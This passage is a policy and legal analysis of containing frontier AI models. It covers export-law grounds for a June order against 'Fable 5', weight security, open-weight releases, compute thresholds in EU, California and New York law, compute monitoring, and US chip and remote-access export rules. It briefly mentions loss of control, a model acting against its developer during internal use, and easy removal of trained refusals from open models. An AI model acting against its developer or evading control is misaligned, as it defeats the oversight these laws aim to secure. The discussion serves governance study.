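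Both grounds assume that something gets exported. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the developer's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem at issue. Outputs may also fit, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not identify any such outputs.

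Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable 5 user, however, sees only the model's answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and three of its earlier advisory opinions treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

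Commerce could answer that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, yet the deemed export rule excludes the runnable version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing runnable software a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

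Rozenshtein calls the government's legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain, but both think a control on weights is defensible and doubt that remote use is an export. The order's restriction on remote use, which took the models offline, therefore had the least legal support.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later but did not give up the theory behind them. The president had set up a voluntary testing process in June, but it is only partly voluntary, because Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

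### Keeping the weights in place

The Mythos and Fable versions share one underlying model, and the strictest safeguards sit outside it, so a spy who copied the weights would get both versions. Developers can restrict who can read the weight files, encrypt them, and watch for unusual transfers.

The size of a model's files makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. If a thief could copy out no more than 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, stealing the whole model would take 100 days. Customers receive mostly text, which takes up far less space, so a tight cap on outgoing data need not interrupt the service. But a developer that sells its model through several cloud companies has to maintain the same protection in every data center where the model runs.

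In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created the first such control. It required a license to send a closed model's weights to any country if training had used 10²⁶ operations or more, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export to most destinations without a license, and the rule set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced US models abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the control did not cover open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Requiring a license for these models would achieve little, because foreign buyers can already download models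 at least as powerful for free.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, although some commentators treat the announcement as the end of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026. The control would not have helped Lutnick in June, since Fable 5's customers never received any weights. It also would not have stopped a thief. A license requirement can make an honest company more careful about where it stores a model, but the company still has to defend the files.

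### After the weights are public

All of these measures stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because every download is a complete copy. Removing the original file does not affect the other copies, and a license that forbids misuse is hard to enforce against people nobody can identify. The developer also cannot repair a mistake in every copy, because anyone running a downloaded model can ignore an update. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could place a new classifier in front of every Fable 5 user.

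People also copy models and modify the copies. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of others, and that free software lets people run compressed models on home computers. The largest models still need expensive hardware. Removing the refusals a developer trained into a model takes little time or money.

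Gomes nevertheless argues that restricting access to models can undermine safety. Most countries cannot train an advanced model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and the United States alone has about three quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters. If governments cut these countries off from open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unauthorized tools, illicit suppliers or providers under weaker rules, where nobody can monitor them. Gomes considers it better to distribute weights widely and build safeguards into the hardware that runs them.

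Gomes identifies a real drawback, but the evidence is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These show that people evade restrictions, but not that withholding a model with exceptional hacking skills leads to more attacks than publishing it would. Gomes also points out that users can strip safeguards from closed models if the developer lets them retrain the models. But that developer can inspect the retraining or stop offering it, and the publisher of an open model can do neither. The proposed hardware safeguards would also have to cover the many chips already in use.

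The objection is stronger against restrictions that shut out defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June order deprived allied countries of tools they were using for cyber defense. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, the former export-control official William Reinsch warns that overly strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers and encourage competitors to develop substitutes, as happened with encryption and communications satellites. He considers controlling too little equally dangerous, because widely sold technology eventually reaches rivals, and he doubts that any technical safeguard is permanent.

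The case for restricting a model is stronger when the model is well ahead of anything the public can obtain and defenders get access, with more of them admitted steadily. Project Glasswing came close to this, although Anthropic alone chose the first members. The case weakens as other developers catch up, and it largely disappears once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers can then download capabilities that defenders still have to apply for. A mistaken restriction can end quickly, as the one on Fable 5 did after 18 days, but nobody can reverse a mistaken release of weights. This favors holding the weights back while it is unclear how dangerous a new model is.

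## Why computing power can be governed and how legal thresholds use it

Nobody can take back published model weights, but governments can still influence who gets the chips to train the next model or to run an existing one on a large scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for using this influence. It argues that compute is an especially good place to intervene compared with data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

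The argument also depends on compute being important to AI progress. If developers could get the same results with ordinary computers, controlling advanced chips would achieve little. In their summary of the paper, Heim and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

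Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. At roughly one kilowatt each, 20,000 chips draw 20 megawatts, as much as a town, so a developer can't easily hide them from the power company. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling.

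Computing power is excludable because chips are physical goods. A manufacturer can refuse to sell them, and a chip that one company is using is unavailable to another. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Once a researcher publishes a better training method, anyone who reads the paper can use it.

Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips, look up how many operations each performs per second and measure how fast they exchange data. Algorithms have no comparable unit. Data can be counted in tokens, but a trillion tokens of textbooks are far more useful to a developer than a trillion tokens of spam.

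The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. At the other end, a few cloud providers, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the world's AI compute. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect many AI developers at once.

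Concentration makes the other properties more useful because governments have fewer sellers to watch, and a buyer refused by one seller has fewer alternatives. However, Ansari warns that the period in which governments can rely on this concentration is getting shorter.

### Three uses of compute governance

Sastry and colleagues divide the uses of compute governance into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using large AI systems. In the EU, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or is expected to, and must include its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*.

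The United States also briefly required reports about hardware. An October 2023 executive order covered computing clusters with fast internal connections that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, so the government would have known about machines capable of a frontier training run before one began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had something to hide.

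Allocation means changing who has compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, a US program that provides researchers with publicly owned compute. It also suggests that governments could buy a large reserve of compute and use it to speed up or slow down AI progress, which is far more ambitious than anything now in place.

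Enforcement means using compute to respond to violations or to prevent dangerous activity. US export controls on advanced chips are the main existing measure. Of the three uses, enforcement comes closest to containment because it can stop someone from training or running a model, whereas visibility only helps a government see that it may need to act.

### Estimating the compute used in training

A law with a compute threshold needs a number that developers can calculate. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

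training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training uses the same two operations per parameter as inference. It then uses about four more to work backward through the model and calculate how each weight should change, for a total of about six.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

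This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 36% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describes two ways to make the estimate, one based on the model's architecture, like the formula above, and one based on the hardware. The hardware method uses the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity the developer used. At 40% of full speed, 20,000 one-petaFLOP chips would finish the example in about 52 days. An inspector could compare the two estimates and ask questions if they were far apart.

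Many models use only part of their network for each token, and their developers should count only the active parameters in the formula. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. California and New York also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that used a further 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations on those stages would push the original model over 10²⁶.

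### What the laws require above their thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. This presumption brings extra duties, though the developer can contest it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the main duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

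These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, impose fines and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

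The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, but it has begun to use its formal powers. Its AI Office sent the first requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An amending law has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or later. Those rules concern how people use AI, and the delay does not affect the duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

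California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an AI policy database, shows that a developer's duties depend on its size. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments for each new model. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

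Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This matters for containment because a model can act against its developer before any customer has access to it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and revenue test. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement that lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

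| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the fullest duties | $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Main duties for large developers | Notify the Commission, test models, reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
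| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened AI safety registration on November 10 and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act a week after registration opened.

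Both state laws define incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. If a spy copied a frontier model, neither law would require anyone to report the theft, at least until somebody got hurt, and by then the state would have lost most of its chance to limit the damage.

### Scrutiny is not containment

None of these laws bans training runs above a certain size. The developer in the example could train its model and release it without asking permission, as long as it met its other duties. Authorities usually use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, and the threshold does not by itself contain dangerous capabilities.

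If a large developer's framework promises to contain models by isolating them during testing, California can now penalize the developer for failing to do so. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its obligations by promising less. The EU goes further. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks and can order them to do more.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which examines legislation through June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while those that resembled existing industry practice passed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this result, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

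Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that transparency is no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He had earlier supported transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them.

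An accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) suggests a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, applied only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Outside evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. If they found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court first and apply the same standards to all equally capable models. The order that took Fable 5 offline that month had no such protections.

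Anthropic's proposed threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the law's 10²⁶ threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The 400-billion-parameter model falls outside SB 53, but Anthropic's proposal would require testing it if its developer were large enough. Anthropic has an interest in its proposal because it already does much of this testing, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does little.

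Even under this proposal, compute only determines which models get tested, and the test results determine what happens next. The proposal has not become law. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that federal testing before release is still voluntary. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make access for testing mandatory but would not require government approval before release.

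### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Compute measures how much work went into training a model, but the model's danger depends on what it can do. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold and less than a thousandth of California's. A specialized model that helped someone design a pathogen might need no more compute than that. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also cover a huge number of harmless models. Heim and colleagues accept this and recommend compute governance mainly for risks from a few models that need a lot of compute.

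A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In March 2024, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered three or four models. If the compute used for leading models has kept doubling every six months, it has since grown about 45-fold, and the threshold now covers models well behind the frontier. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

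A law could instead define dangerous models by their capabilities, as Warner's bill does. This fits the law's purpose better but is harder to apply. A developer must build and test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and could avoid coverage by testing badly. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a law based on compute can impose duties while they can still change their plans. SB 53 directs officials reviewing its definitions to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check this.

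Compute is therefore more useful for selecting models to test than for deciding which ones are dangerous. Testing a harmless model above the threshold takes some of its developer's time and money, but it is more serious to miss a dangerous model below the threshold, which may get no scrutiny. This favors a fairly low threshold, perhaps with an exemption for companies with little revenue. But that exemption would also cover a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model, so such models need separate rules.

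### Checking the numbers without spying on customers

Regulators mostly have to rely on developers to report how much compute they used, even though compute may be easy to quantify. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures or detect unreported training runs. Uuk describes an open letter in November 2026 that urged the EU to build the capacity to check these reports.

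Checking would require monitoring how customers use data centers, which creates a privacy problem. Companies train models on confidential records, and a developer's use of compute can reveal its commercial plans. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that giving more people access to such information makes leaks more likely.

They reply that monitors need very little of it. Cloud providers already record the type of chips a customer rents and the hours of use for billing. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the threshold.

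Such a system could exempt almost everyone. A customer who rented a single one-petaFLOP chip and ran it continuously at 40% of full speed would need about 70 million hours, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues would likewise limit identity checks to those who buy large amounts of cloud compute directly.

The reply works less well when a customer tries to avoid detection. A developer could divide a training run among several providers so that each saw only a small part. The providers could detect this only by sharing records about many customers, most of whom had done nothing unusual. They would also miss any company that trained on its own chips. A meter built into the chip might avoid both problems, but nobody has a working prototype.

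Software that classifies customers' computing jobs can help, but it produces false alarms. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though no one has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 computing jobs are AI training and that the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. If each alarm led to an inspection of the customer's files, customers would lose considerable privacy. Providers could reduce this loss by first ruling out every customer with too few chip-hours to matter.

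California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, which protects trade secrets but means outsiders must rely on officials to notice problems. Both states will publish anonymous summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

### The power to decide who gets compute

Whoever controls compute can also abuse that control. Heim and colleagues warn that officials might use this control corruptly or to gain power, that companies might shape the rules to suit themselves, and that compute governance could help authoritarian governments stay in office. Several of the original paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate its competitors. The summary acknowledges this and calls readers' suspicion healthy.

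Compute is already concentrated, so a few chipmakers and cloud companies decide who gets it even if governments stay out. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had formed partnerships with large US technology companies to obtain compute. A public program that gives compute to universities or poorer countries would spread that power more widely. SB 53 takes a step toward this by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing resource for California.

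This answer doesn't justify every kind of government control, because governments have powers that companies lack. Heim and colleagues therefore propose limits on what regulators may demand and from whom, along with public consultation, whistleblower protection and judicial review. They would exclude small-scale computing and impose restrictions in advance only for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards.

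How much protection is needed depends on what the government can do. A duty to report large training runs affects a few wealthy companies and gives officials little power over them. Officials have far more power when they can deny chips to a company or a whole country, and the safeguards on that power are the weakest. BIS can restrict chip sales through the same kind of private letter that Anthropic received in June.

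## Export controls on chips and on rented computing power

The US government has changed direction on its published chip export rules several times since 2022. In November 2026 it extended them to remote access, the use of chips in another country's data center over a network.

### How a license works

Suppose a company in California wants to ship 2,000 AI chips to a data center in Malaysia. It first classifies the chip, mainly by TPP. Under limits set in October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most restricted class. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can fall into the same class if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. Without this rule, a manufacturer could avoid the limit by splitting a restricted chip into several smaller ones.

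The company then checks the destination and the customer. A chip may need a license for China but not for Germany. However, a customer in Germany counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Some uses, such as supporting a foreign military, can require a license even when the chip and destination alone would not.

If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense and State. The decision depends heavily on the review policy for that kind of sale. Some sales face a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good argument, while others are reviewed case by case, with no presumption either way. BIS can also grant a license with conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips.

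An exporter is responsible for what it knows about a sale. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. For example, an exporter that ships 2,000 chips to a month-old company with no website can't expect to be excused for not knowing who was behind the company.

### Reaching chips made in other countries

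Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a chip could travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on such technology. Leading chip factories rely on American equipment and design software, so nearly every advanced AI chip falls under US rules wherever it goes. A Taiwanese seller therefore needs a US license to ship a chip to China, and a Malaysian owner needs one to resell it there.

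A Chinese designer could also try to have a foreign factory make a restricted chip for it. Factories and packaging companies must therefore presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless they have accepted grounds not to. The November 2026 rule narrowed those grounds for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips, as Morrison Foerster explains. The rule also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

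These controls let the US government restrict sales between two foreign companies, but only as long as foreign factories need American technology and governments such as Taiwan's cooperate.

### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The US government first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes one aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries by denying them high-end chips. The government had previously been willing to restrict sales to China's military. But China's policy of "military-civil fusion" tied the armed forces so closely to commercial companies that controls on the military alone could not work, so the new controls covered civilian buyers too.

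The 2022 limits applied only to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that had slower connections but could do much the same work. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS itself concluded China could still get chips that trained models nearly as well as the best available. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test and relying on TPP and performance per unit of chip area. It also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and added more companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that face extra restrictions.

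The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world. It divided countries into three tiers, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The closest US allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other rivals remained shut out. CSIS interprets the caps as an admission that the government couldn't track every buyer. With fewer spare chips around the world, fewer could end up in China. Companies in the middle tier could import more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict standards.

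The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group for chipmakers, objected strongly in its comments (SIA (2025)) that the outgoing administration had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. It called the approach "poorly calibrated" and denied that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. After the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure which parts of the text still reflected BIS policy, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS settled the matter in November 2026 by replacing the unused worldwide requirement with one for listed countries.

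### The January 2026 rule for China

The Trump administration relaxed the controls on China before it tightened those on other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, though exporters still need a license.

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily, since it has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips are too powerful to qualify.

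Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, matters most for inference, because a model's active weights must be read to produce each token. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes, an H200 can read them 48 times a second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. (When it serves many users at once, each reading can produce a token for every one of them.) A limit on TPP alone would miss a chip that calculated slowly but read its memory very quickly, even though such a chip could be excellent for running models.

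Most of the other conditions protect supply in the United States. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. Because this cap lets companies with larger American sales export more, Tom's Hardware expects Nvidia and AMD to benefit and smaller chipmakers to lose out. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer can't repeat the A800 strategy by designing a new chip just below the limits.

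Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from it in the United States. The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications, which should prevent a seller from passing off a better chip as an H200. Chips made in Taiwan must first be shipped to the United States because the relaxed policy covers only exports from there.

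The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users who are located in, or whose parent companies are located in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. According to Tom's Hardware, the buyer also may not transfer trained models to undisclosed or prohibited users.

These conditions identify who will use the chips but do little to restrict how they use them. A laboratory can confirm that a box contains H200s, but it can't tell whether the buyer will train a shopping assistant or a model that breaks into power grids. The rule may slow dangerous development in China by limiting the quality and number of chips it can buy, but BIS has very little control over how the chips are used once it approves a sale.

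### Is BIS still granting licenses?

BIS has approved the sale of many chips to China, but few had arrived by mid-2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a House committee released in November. BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to these records, which mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". ServerNews' Russian-language report *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) cites a much lower Bloomberg total of 272,000 approved as of May. The two counts may cover different chips or licenses. The approved customers include companies that the Pentagon lists as assisting China's military, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2022.

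In July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). One obstacle was that China requires its own import licenses and wants its companies to buy domestic chips. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China let ByteDance and Tencent receive limited numbers of H200s in August.

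Kessler seems to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that he had pressed his staff in recent months to approve them faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). That report appeared on November 19, so BIS was probably still processing applications well after May, although the committee's records don't cover that period.

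Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had permission, according to a November 18 Bloomberg story carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). As of December 2026, the case-by-case policy still exists, but the main company it was written for is not using it. Nvidia could resume sales without any change in the law. Senators have introduced bills that would let Congress review licenses for advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

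### How renting stayed outside the controls

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could legally rent them in another country. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that data centers could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a license.

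This made some sense when cloud computing mostly meant websites and office software. It makes much less sense for AI, because a developer can train a model on rented chips and download the weights when the rental ends.

In August 2026, the US government was examining how Chinese developers legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. In January, the House had passed its bill on remote access and BIS had relaxed the H200 policy. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes these two moves as mixed signals about what the United States was trying to accomplish.

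### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before the bill became law. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", because an executive order now tells agencies to use the new term. In the rule, the term means AI of any kind, whereas Bostrom and most other writers on AI safety use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

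The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to receive them.

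The rule controls the chips in a rented computer and doesn't simply declare that renting it out is an export. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

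BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones, since a Chinese company already needed a license to buy the same chips. The control also relies on a more familiar legal power than the June order on Fable 5 did, because BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods, and here a physical chip crosses a border.

The license requirement continues to apply after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. Export law often exempts products in which American parts make up only a small share of the value, but a server manufacturer cannot use that exemption here.

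The threshold covers "linked" data centers as well as single ones. Data centers are linked if their operators connect them so they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule just by dividing its chips among several buildings.

Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to a company that rents them out, because customers move to faster hardware every few years. The threat would matter less to an operator that planned to close or did not expect to buy from an American supplier again.

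BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. It reasoned that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement applies regardless of the final user, but companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. For example, an American cloud provider can expand in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both still need a license if they serve Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS can add more countries to the list, and it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls to punish governments that tolerate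 evasion.

A Chinese company's access to H200s and similar chips now depends on where the chips are and whether it buys or rents them.

| What the Chinese company wants to do | US policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | License needed; case-by-case review under the January conditions |
| Buy more powerful AI chips for use in China | License needed; presumption of denial |
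| Buy H200s for its own data center in another foreign country | License needed; presumption of denial |
| Rent more than 12 million TPP in another foreign country | License needed; case-by-case review |
| Rent a smaller amount there | No license under the remote-access rule |
| Rent chips inside the United States | Outside the remote-access rule |

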